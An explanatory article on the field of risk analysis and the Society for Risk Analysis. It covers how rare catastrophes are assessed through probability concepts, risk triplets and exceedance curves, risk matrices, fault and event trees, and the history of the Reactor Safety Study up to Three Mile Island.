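# Risk Analysis and the Society for Risk Analysis: How the Field Assesses Rare Catastrophes

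## What risk analysis is and who practises it

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what to do about it. Engineers apply it to dams and reactors, toxicologists to food and drinking water, and insurers to hurricanes. Its main professional body is the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA), founded in 1980 and based in the United States. The society's *Exhibitor Prospectus & Sponsorship Opportunities* defines risk analysis broadly to include risk assessment, characterisation, communication, management and policy, whether the risk concerns one person or the whole world.

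Rare catastrophes are a small but difficult part of this work, because there are few or no past cases to count. A road-safety analyst can count last year's crashes, but someone estimating the likelihood of a reactor meltdown or nuclear war has to reason from the parts of the system, near misses and expert opinion.

### Hazard and risk, assessment and management

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactor, a pathogen or an asteroid. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Lightning, for example, is a hazard, but it poses very little risk to someone indoors. The idea of weighing likelihood together with severity is much older than the field. *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science* traces it to the Port-Royal *Logic*, a seventeenth-century work that drew on Pascal's thinking about chance. The *Logic* observes that many people are terrified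 of thunder. It argues that this terror is unreasonable if what they fear is death, because fear should depend on the probability of a harm as well as its severity.

Regulators still disagree over whether a hazard alone should be enough to trigger a rule. The society's *2025 Conference Program* (2025) includes a roundtable whose organisers complained that some regulators and scientists want to ban substances for being carcinogenic or damaging DNA, based on the hazard rather than the risk. They called this a long-standing issue in Europe that is now growing in the United States. The complaint seems fair for a chemical whose doses can be measured, but it is weaker where nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm with any confidence. *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles*, a statement by an SRA expert group (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018), gives precaution more weight as the stakes and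 uncertainties grow, and precaution often means acting on a hazard before the risk is known.

The distinction between risk assessment and risk management comes mainly from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council known in the field as the Red Book. The report divides assessment into four steps. If a solvent has leaked into a town's water, for example, hazard identification determines whether the solvent can cause cancer. Dose-response assessment estimates how much the chance of cancer rises with each increase in dose. Exposure assessment establishes how much of the solvent the townspeople drink. Risk characterisation combines these findings into an estimate of the extra cases to expect, with its uncertainties. Risk management uses that estimate to decide whether to close the wells, filter the water or accept the risk, considering what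 each option would cost and who would bear the cost. The Red Book recommended that agencies keep assessment and management conceptually distinct but not assign them to separate institutions.

According to *The social amplification of risk framework*, the report became the standard reference for government agencies and later for large corporations, and it drew indirectly on earlier assessments of nuclear accidents. The syllabus of a full-day workshop at the society's 2025 meeting still included the report's four steps.

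Keeping assessment and management apart can make analyses less useful to managers. One of SRA's specialty groups wrote a quality test to tell analysts and managers what to expect of a good analysis. Some managers replied that an analysis could meet every technical requirement and still not suit the decision they had to make. The 2025 meeting included a roundtable on the problem.

People also disagree about whether assessment can be free of value judgements. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* accepts that values decide which risks to study, how to frame them and how to weigh the consequences. It argues only that the interpretation of evidence within an assessment can stay neutral. The organisers of another 2025 roundtable started instead from the view that calling something a risk already implies that something is worth protecting. The two positions can be reconciled, since analysts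 can choose what to protect before they look at the evidence, without letting that choice affect how they interpret it. In practice the two steps are hard to separate, because an analyst may have to make a value judgement in the middle of a calculation, such as whether to count injuries as well as deaths.

### Two meanings of probability, two kinds of uncertainty

A risk analyst's probability can mean one of two things. One is frequentist probability, which Aven and colleagues define as the limiting fraction of times an event would occur if the same situation could be repeated without end. For example, the probability of rolling a six with a fair die is one in six because about a sixth of the throws in a very long run would come up six.

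Suppose a traveller wonders, halfway to the airport, whether the iron is still on. This morning will not recur, and the iron is either on or off, so a probability here expresses a degree of belief. Aven and colleagues use an urn to put such beliefs on a common scale. A traveller who puts the probability at 0.1 is as unsure about the iron being on as about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. In their notation this is P(A | K), the probability of event A given K, everything the assessor knows. An assessor who does not want to commit to a single figure can give an interval. An interval from 0.1 to 0.2 means that the event seems at least as likely as drawing one particular ball out of ten, and at most as likely as drawing one out of five.

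Analysts also separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the events themselves, such as a bus coming a few minutes early one day and a few minutes late the next. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when a visitor does not know whether the bus runs on Sundays. The visitor can find that out from a timetable, but the timetable will not reduce the daily variation in arrival times.

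For a common hazard, analysts can measure the variation from good records, and little other uncertainty remains. For a disaster that has happened once or never, a large part of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. The probabilities are then mostly degrees of belief, which are only as good as the knowledge behind them. Two analysts may both assign a probability of 0.1 to an event, one after studying decades of records and the other on a hunch, and the number alone will not show the difference. Aven and colleagues therefore ask that a probability come with a description of the knowledge it rests on, such as a list of the assumptions and a judgement of how strong that knowledge is.

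### How the society arose

The society grew out of American arguments about pollution and cancer. In *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000*, the society's official historians, Deisler and Schwing, start the modern story with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which alerted the public to hidden environmental dangers. They credit Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper in *Science* as perhaps the first systematic study of risk as a problem for society. During the 1970s Congress passed many environmental and health laws, which new agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had to turn into rules.

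Cancer dominated the debate. News stories about actual or possible carcinogens came so often that someone coined the phrase "carcinogen of the week", and some careless reporting added to the public's fear of cancer. The National Cancer Institute tested many chemicals on animals, usually setting the top dose at the most the animals could tolerate, and in 1972 the International Agency for Research on Cancer in Lyon began publishing its conclusions about individual substances. Many chemicals caused tumours in animals at these doses, but this did not establish whether they did so in people at the far lower doses people encounter. Regulators had to extrapolate beyond the conditions they could observe. Anyone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster faces a more severe form of the same problem.

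People who worked on such questions had no journal of their own. Early in 1979 Robert Cumming, a scientist in the Biology Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked colleagues in the United States and abroad whether they wanted one, and they did. He and Robert Tardiff of the National Academy of Sciences called together a steering group, which met in Washington on 1 October 1979. The group concluded that a scientific society should own the journal and control its editorial policy, and the Society for Risk Analysis was created for that purpose. Its certificate of incorporation is dated 28 August 1980. The first issue of *Risk Analysis* appeared in March 1981 (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, *Interdisciplinary Vision*, 2005), and the society's first elected officers took their posts that June. In 1983 Jeanne Kasperson, an expert on the risk literature, and the geographer Robert Kates still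 called risk analysis "an unruly adolescent field".

### The society today

SRA now has close to 1,000 members, according to its prospectus. In 2005 Thompson and colleagues put the figure at about 2,000, from 43 countries. The counts may cover different groups, since the society says its regional organisations have many more members, but a real decline would fit other evidence. Thompson and colleagues already reported that spin-off organisations had drawn members away, notably in engineering and exposure assessment. At the 2025 meeting, a panel of younger researchers discussed whether risk research is in decline, a question raised at earlier conferences, at a time when some countries have cut back their dedicated research groups.

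About a third of the members (34 per cent) work at universities, a fifth work as consultants and 8 per cent work in government. The largest discipline is engineering and technology, at 26 per cent, followed by the social sciences at 21 per cent and the medical and health sciences at 18 per cent. Natural scientists account for only 5 per cent. Members can join any of 16 specialty groups, up from nine in 2005, on subjects including microbes, occupational health, and security and defence. The largest group has about 430 members, according to the society's *Decision Analysis and Risk Specialty Group* page, and promotes the use of risk and decision analysis in actual decisions. The journal grew from about 30 articles a year at the start to more than 120 a year by 2005, in fairly even proportions from the life, physical and social sciences.

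The program of the annual meeting roughly shows what members work on. The December 2025 meeting had 86 parallel sessions. Ten had "climate" in the title and ten had "infrastructure", including one that had both. Five dealt with chemicals, including one on talc and one on PFAS (a family of very persistent industrial compounds). About as many dealt with food, and six already dealt with artificial intelligence.

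Very little of the programme dealt with extreme hazards. No session title contained the word "catastrophic" or "existential". One contained "extreme risk", and the three talks in that session were about Ukraine's highways, the resilience of Lithuanian society and National Science Foundation funding for social research on risk. The session on pandemics had one talk on sharing the load between hospitals and three on how the public judges vaccines, privacy and COVID-19. The programme also included a talk on inadvertent nuclear war, a five-minute talk on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and a roundtable on space that covered asteroids.

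Titles are a crude measure, because methods made for rare disasters can appear under other headings. Still, the pattern fits the society's history. SRA began with chemicals and health, its members work on what the agencies and firms that employ them will fund, and some of the engineers have moved to other organizations. Anyone looking for the best work on reactor accidents or asteroid impacts would have to search well outside SRA.

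The society's 2026 meeting runs from 6 to 10 December in Atlanta, and its *Annual Meeting* page gives the theme as "Navigating Seismic Shifts". The *Call for Abstracts and Submission Instructions* (2026) invites work on risks at every scale from the individual to the global, so the rules do not exclude work on catastrophes.

### A science of its own?

The Society for Risk Analysis has asked for decades what its members, who include food toxicologists and power grid specialists, have in common. When it announced a session on the foundations of the field, it conceded that its people come from so many areas that a unifying set of theories, principles and methods is hard to define (Society for Risk Analysis, 2017).

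Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, is the most persistent advocate of treating risk analysis as a separate science. In *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (2014), he and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson judge a field by its subject matter, its success in producing the best available knowledge on that subject, and the norms that guide its inquiries. They conclude that risk analysis qualifies as a science. Aven went further in *An Emerging New Risk Analysis Science* (2018). Critics point out that risk assessments explain little and carry large uncertainties, which looks damaging if the field's purpose is accurate prediction. Aven replies that the field's own product is knowledge about how to understand, assess, communicate and manage risk, and that a method can be sound even when its estimates span a wide range.

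*Core Subjects of Risk Analysis* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018), written by Aven's expert group for the Society for Risk Analysis, distinguishes applied from generic risk analysis. Applied risk analysis produces knowledge about a particular subject, such as a drug, a bridge or the climate. Generic risk analysis produces the concepts and methods that all such studies use. The paper compares the field with statistics, where people may work on crop yields or clinical trials but must all know a common core to be called statisticians. Its proposed core for risk analysis has five parts: fundamentals, risk assessment, perception and communication, management and governance, and solving real problems. This core is meant to guide courses up to a two-year master's degree. The companion *Fundamental Principles* recommends how to do risk analysis well.

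Others think the field brings several disciplines together rather than being one of its own. A 1999 history by Rechard, quoted in *Risk Analysis and Society*, calls risk assessment a "hybrid discipline" that applies the current state of science to decisions, and denies that it is a distinct branch of science. Rechard drew partly on a 1981 piece by Cumming, whose wish for a journal had led to the society's founding. More recently, Feng described an "ecosystem of interconnected research" rather than a single discipline in KeAi's *What are risk sciences?*. The field's history offers some support for this view. Technical assessment and the study of how people perceive risk developed at the same time but, according to *The social amplification of risk framework*, remained largely unintegrated.

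Outward signs of a discipline do not settle whether risk analysis is a science. An expert group of the Society for Risk Analysis (2015) cited the field's journals, conferences and "quite a few" professorships as marks of a science. Three years later the *Fundamental Principles*, written by a group with many of the same members, said that there were "rather few" professorships and degree programmes worldwide, and that research funders' lists of sciences omit risk analysis.

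The disagreement affects what risk analysts can contribute to assessing rare catastrophes. If generic risk analysis exists in Aven's sense, someone who learned it on reactors has expertise to offer on pandemics or AI. On the hybrid view, that person can mostly help virologists and computer scientists organise what they already know. The comparison with statistics probably holds for the tools, since a fault tree works the same way for any machine, but it holds less well for the underlying concepts. Aven and colleagues themselves describe the lack of agreement on the field's scientific pillars as chaotic, and their list of core subjects leaves open how best to conceptualise risk because the society's members still disagree about it.

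## Describing a risk: scenarios, probabilities and consequences

The Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee early on to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly, according to *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997). Stan Kaplan and John Garrick had already proposed a definition in the first issue of the society's journal. *Three influential risk foundation papers from the 80s and 90s* (Aven, 2020) counts their paper among the most influential in the field, at least among engineers, but questions whether it remains state of the art.

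### The set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

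Each scenario is a category. For example, "a pipe breaks" covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or analysts would count the same accident twice. Kaplan and Garrick add a final category for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Damage can be measured in more than one dimension, such as the number of people exposed and the dose they receive. For a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by train, analysts produced a table that gave the probability of at least a certain number of people receiving at least a certain dose of radiation. The chance of at least one person being exposed ranged from about 12 in a million for at least the smallest dose to under 2 in a million for at least the largest.

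### From a list to a curve

Suppose a depot near a town stores chlorine in two large tanks. The table lists five invented accidents in order of severity. Its last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom, as Kaplan and Garrick do.

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly probability | Yearly probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hose leaks during unloading | 1 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
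| A pipe breaks | 5 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| One tank bursts, wind blowing away from the town | 20 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| One tank bursts, wind blowing towards the town | 300 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| Both tanks burst at night, wind blowing towards the town | 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a descending staircase. The chance of at least 100 deaths is the same as the chance of at least 300, 1 in 10,000 a year, because no accident on the list kills between 100 and 299 people. Real releases come in every size, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the steps. This line, called an exceedance curve, shows how often to expect losses of at least a given size. When the losses are deaths, it is called an F-N curve, and some regulators draw limits on it to decide which risks to tolerate.

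Analysts usually plot these curves on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. On these scales, the curve levels off on the left at the probability of any damage and falls on the right towards the largest possible damage. Kaplan and Garrick's best-known examples come from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

When two designs' risk curves cross, neither design is simply riskier than the other. For example, if the depot's owner replaced the two large tanks with twenty small ones, minor leaks would probably become more common, but no single burst could kill 2,000 people. An analyst could still rank the designs by weighting each level of damage and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this discards a great deal of information. They would rather show both curves to the decision-maker and ask whether the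 preferred design is worth its extra cost.

### A family of curves

People who see an exceedance curve tend to ask how confident the analyst is in it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study also complained mainly about uncertainty in the curves. To deal with this uncertainty, Kaplan and Garrick imagine running the depot for millions of years and counting how often each scenario occurs, which would give its frequency, φᵢ. Nobody can do this, so the analyst expresses uncertainty about the frequency as a probability distribution, pᵢ(φᵢ), and the triplet becomes (sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ).

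For accidents that kill at least 300 people, for example, an analyst might give a probability of 0.5 to a frequency of once in 100,000 years, 0.45 to once in 10,000 years and 0.05 to once in 1,000 years. The average is

0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.45 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0001

This matches the table, but a single curve does not show that half of the total comes from the 5 per cent chance that the tanks are much worse than they look.

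Repeating the exercise for every number of deaths gives a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. On the 95 per cent curve, the frequency for 300 deaths is once in 10,000 years, so the analyst is 95 per cent confident that the true frequency is no higher.

### When expected loss misleads

The simplest summary of a set of triplets is the expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For the depot, this is 0.105 deaths a year, or about one every ten years. This figure describes the risk poorly, because the depot will probably kill nobody for twenty years but could kill 2,000 people in a night.

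The problem is worse for larger disasters. Suppose one activity kills exactly one person every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Both have an expected loss of one death a year. Over a century, the first kills 100 people, while the second has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a million.

A mistake about the second activity is also much harder to discover. If the first activity really killed ten people a year, this would soon be clear from the records. If the yearly chance of a disaster from the second were really 1 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, a century without one would still be 99.9 per cent likely. Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, and prefer to say that it is probability and consequence.

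Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, keep expected loss as one measure among several. They separate seven broad definitions of risk from the measures that analysts use to describe it. The measures include:

- probability combined with severity;
- the probability of a hazard combined with the vulnerability of whatever it strikes;
- Kaplan and Garrick's triplets;
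- specified consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them and the knowledge behind both;
- expected consequences, such as deaths per year or per 100 million hours of exposure;
- expected disutility, which can give extra weight to very large losses;
- a possibility distribution, which is an alternative to a probability distribution.

The glossary treats none of these as the risk itself, and says the right choice depends on the situation. It calls expected consequences "informative for large populations and individual risk, but not otherwise". A car insurer with a million customers can rely on an average, because its total claims will usually be close to the expected total. The average also works for one person's own risk. In a country of ten million equally exposed people, either of the two activities above gives each resident a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from it each year. A resident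 who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer one, but the government does, because a million deaths at once could overwhelm the hospitals and much else.

### Adding the background knowledge

Terje Aven prefers the fourth description on the list, (C′, Q, K). C′ stands for the specified consequences, Q for a measure of uncertainty about them (usually a probability), and K for the background knowledge that Aven wants stated alongside any probability. In *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, Aven (2010) presents his framework as more general than Kaplan and Garrick's.

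Stating K matters most for rare events, because a tiny probability often depends on an assumption. For example, the table's figure for both tanks bursting might depend on inspectors finding any crack in time. In an example from Aven's slides, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a probability below one in ten million holds only if a stated assumption is true. Aven's test for safe food therefore requires both a small enough probability of harm and strong enough knowledge behind that probability.

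*Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) suggests judging the strength of the knowledge by how well the assumptions are justified, how much reliable and relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well they understand the processes involved. For an unprecedented disaster, the knowledge may be weak on all four counts even when the calculation is faultless.

Norway's petroleum regulator, the PSA, adopted this view in 2015. Its *clarification of the risk concept* defines risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty". The stated aim is to keep companies from making important decisions on too flimsy a basis. NORSOK Z-013, the industry's main standard for risk assessment, followed in 2024. According to *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025), the standard proposes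 a method for rating each assumption by how likely it is to fail, how much the result would change if it did, and how strong the supporting knowledge is.

In principle, Kaplan and Garrick's approach already accounts for this. Their probabilities depend on the evidence, and weak evidence should produce a wide family of curves. Kaplan describes a curve that starts out "very fat" and narrows as evidence comes in. But this works only if the curves reflect the analyst's doubts about the assumptions. An analyst who takes the inspections for granted can produce a narrow family of curves that is badly wrong. A written list of assumptions at least lets someone else notice the problem.

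Other critics object to how Aven's ideas work in practice. Haavik, Kongsvik and Vigen (2023), in *Risk in transit*, interviewed oil company staff and consultants about Norway's new definition. The definition had made people more aware of uncertainty, but companies understood uncertainty in different ways, which made it harder for the regulator to audit them in a structured way. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object to Aven's broad use of "black swan", a popular term for an extreme surprise. They would keep the term for events that nobody had conceived of, and think a wider meaning leads to poor risk management.

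Aven and the glossary define knowledge as justified belief, dropping the usual requirement that the belief be true, since nobody can know today whether a reactor will fail next year. Lindaas and Bakken (2025), in *The Epistemology of Risk*, question why anyone should then prefer the better-justified belief. Justification is usually valued because it leads towards truth, and without that goal the argument for it is circular. Aven links justification to processes that generally produce true beliefs. This seems a reasonable answer for hazards common enough to check, but it is weaker for rare disasters, where few outcomes exist to show whether a process is reliable.

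I also find no rule for trading the two parts off.

A regulator still has to decide whether a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster, estimated from weak knowledge, is better or worse than a 1-in-100,000 chance estimated from strong knowledge.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a much simpler description, the risk matrix, which is a table with ratings of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for an acceptable risk, yellow for one to watch and reduce if possible, and red for one that requires action. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that matrices were used to assess terrorism, highway construction and climate change risks, but found little research on whether they improve decisions. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of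 hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

A matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak would get the lowest rating for severity and rank as a medium risk, while the large one would rank as high. Yet the small leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

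Cox's proof that a matrix can do worse than chance needs only two rows and two columns. Let frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. Hazards that are low on both get a low rating, hazards that are high on both get a high rating, and the rest get a medium one. Now suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so that frequency equals a constant minus severity. With a constant of 0.75, two hazards might look like this:

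- Hazard A has a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65. Its risk, in the sense of frequency times severity, is 0.065, and its rating is medium.
- Hazard B has a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35. Its risk is 0.14, and its rating is low.

The matrix puts A first, although B's risk is more than twice as large. Along the whole line, hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 get a low rating but have a risk above 0.125, while all the others get a medium rating but have a risk below 0.125. Whenever the matrix ranks one of these hazards above another, the ranking is wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

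In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested the problem on real hazards, using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. They found ranking reversals only after adding invented data points. They concluded that the practical problem was limited, and that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their test is only mildly reassuring, because it covered few hazards and risks within the low category alone differed a thousandfold.

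Practitioners mostly defend matrices as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them because they get people talking, focus attention and present information concisely. In a later reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the critique tests poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information that goes into them. This defence is fair when a matrix supports discussion, but weaker when an organisation uses the colours to divide up its safety budget.

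Better design removes some of the errors but creates a difficulty for rare catastrophes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that three rules leave only one way to colour a three-colour matrix with three or four rows and columns. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, small changes must not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. The whole bottom row must then be green, so any disaster in the lowest category of probability counts as a low risk, however many people it would kill. The proof relies on scales that start at zero, so a matrix whose lowest row has a floor, such as one in a million a year, can avoid this result.

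Organisations have drawn different conclusions from these problems. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues report that the 2024 Norwegian standard no longer uses a matrix to present results. Weather services, however, increasingly use matrices to decide on warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a framework meant to prevent perverse warnings and let forecasters check how well the warnings performed.

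## Tracing how a disaster could happen: event trees and fault trees

The chlorine depot example gave the probability of each accident. At a real depot, someone would have to work these out, and if no tank had ever burst, there would be no record of bursts to estimate from. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a possible disaster into scenarios and computes each scenario's probability from the probabilities of its parts. Large tanks hardly ever burst, but valves stick and pumps fail to start often enough that engineers know roughly how frequently to expect these failures.

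### A worked example

In an invented example, a chemical plant has a vessel that will explode unless cooling water keeps flowing around it. The analysts first list the starting events, meaning anything that could disrupt normal operation and require a safeguard to act. They search operating records and go through the drawings, asking what would happen if each part failed. One such event is a breakdown of the main cooling pump, which they expect once in 100 years.

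Next they draw an event tree, a diagram that runs forward from the starting event and forks at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. This plant has one safeguard, a backup cooling system with two pumps, either of which can cool the vessel alone. The tree therefore has one fork. If the backup system works, the plant shuts down safely, and if it fails, the vessel explodes.

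To find out how likely the backup system is to fail, the analysts draw a fault tree. It runs backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. For this plant, the tree reads as follows:

- Backup cooling fails if pump A fails AND pump B fails.
- Pump A fails if its motor does not start (probability 0.006), OR its valve sticks (0.003), OR a technician has left the valve shut after maintenance (0.001).
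- Pump B fails for the same three reasons, with the same probabilities.

At an OR gate the analysts add, so each pump fails once in 100 demands. Adding slightly overstates the answer, because it counts cases with two causes twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. At an AND gate they multiply, provided the causes are independent. Both pumps then fail together once in 10,000 demands. Since the plant needs them once in 100 years, the yearly probability of an explosion is

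0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000

A real fault tree may have thousands of entries, so analysts use a computer to reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to bring the system down, and it is minimal if the system would survive if any one of those failures didn't happen. This example has nine, each pairing one of pump A's three problems with one of pump B's. The most likely is that neither motor starts, which makes up more than a third of the total. A cut set with only one member deserves special attention because that single failure can bring down the whole system.

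Now suppose that one technician services both pumps on the same morning, and that a misprint in the manual leads to both valves staying shut. This is a common-cause failure, one cause that disables several safeguards which the analysts had counted as independent. It accounts for a tenth of each pump's failures, and it is a cut set with one member. The other nine-tenths are still independent, so the probability that both pumps fail is

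0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.001081

The yearly probability of an explosion rises to about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the first estimate, although each pump is as reliable as before. Buying a third identical pump would barely help. It would cut the risk a hundredfold if the pumps failed independently, but if the same technician services all three, the risk falls only to about 1 in 100,000. Correcting the manual would reduce the risk far more and cost almost nothing.

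Analysts put known shared causes, such as a common power supply, directly into the trees. For the rest, they often assume that a certain fraction of failures will affect every copy of a part at once, as in the calculation above. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor.

Leaving out shared causes can produce absurdly low estimates of risk. In the late 1960s, American engineers argued about how often a reactor would suffer an upset and then fail to shut down. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Government staff thought the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. E. P. Epler, a consultant who gave a similar figure, had allowed for causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that could disable all the duplicate parts at once. Such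 a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full test of PRA on nuclear power came out of a public relations problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted the nuclear industry and also regulated it. In 1957 it published a report, WASH-740, which estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people but offered only expert opinion on how likely this was. An unpublished update in 1965 raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 because reactors had grown. Wellock writes that a contractor tried to add probabilities, with hopeless results. One method implied that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, and another put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the update, the commission refused but promised a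 new study.

This became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The new regulator had taken over the work when Congress broke up the old commission. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They examined two plants in detail, one for each of the main American reactor types, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

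Rasmussen's team had planned to rely on fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US missile programme. Fault trees worked well for single systems but poorly for the way a reactor's safety systems affect one another, so the team added event trees. Its simplified event tree for a large pipe break has four forks, for electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. Four forks give 16 possible paths, but the other systems all need electricity, so the branch where the power fails has no later forks. This removes about half the paths. Across all its event trees, the team began with about 130,000 conceivable sequences. Some 650 were physically possible, and only 78 were likely enough to affect the result.

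The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once every 200 years across 100 reactors. It thought the true rate was almost certainly no higher than 3 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. Many nuclear experts had expected a figure closer to one in a million per reactor. But the team also concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back the radioactive material or the molten fuel would sink into the ground beneath the building.

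In the pressurised-water reactor that the team studied, small pipe breaks, between half an inch and two inches across, contributed more to the chance of a meltdown than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Small breaks were ten times as likely as large ones, and the pumps meant to deal with them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

The team also found a weakness in a pair of valves that kept high-pressure reactor water out of weaker pipes leading outside the containment building. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and the plant would depend on the other. This fault dominated the probability of a large release from that reactor, and the team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978.

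The public mostly heard about the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The yearly chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people was one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. According to Wellock, the comparisons were included at the urging of James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power.

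These comparisons were misleading. The figures for cars came from tens of thousands of actual deaths a year, while those for reactors came from a long calculation about events that had never happened. The death tolls in the main graphs also left out cancers that would appear years later. Elsewhere in the summary, the Reactor Safety Study estimated 170 of these cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year.

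### Rejection and revival

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate for a meltdown was too high or too low, but were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had allowed for an error of a factor of five, which the reviewers thought too small because the data were limited, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had applied its results from two reactors to a hundred without accounting for the differences between them.

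The most damaging example from Lewis and colleagues concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to slide in. If each rod fails once in 10,000 times, independently, the answer is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all the rods, the answer is 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), which is 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one average to the other.

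The commission accepted the review. In a statement to Congress dated 18 January, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that the commission did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. He also supported wider use of PRA in regulation, but the public rebuke made more of an impression. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the episode, a former official recalled the rebuke's "chilling effect on the staff".

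Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes how it happened. A pump in the cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, so they shut off pumps they needed, and the fuel began to melt.

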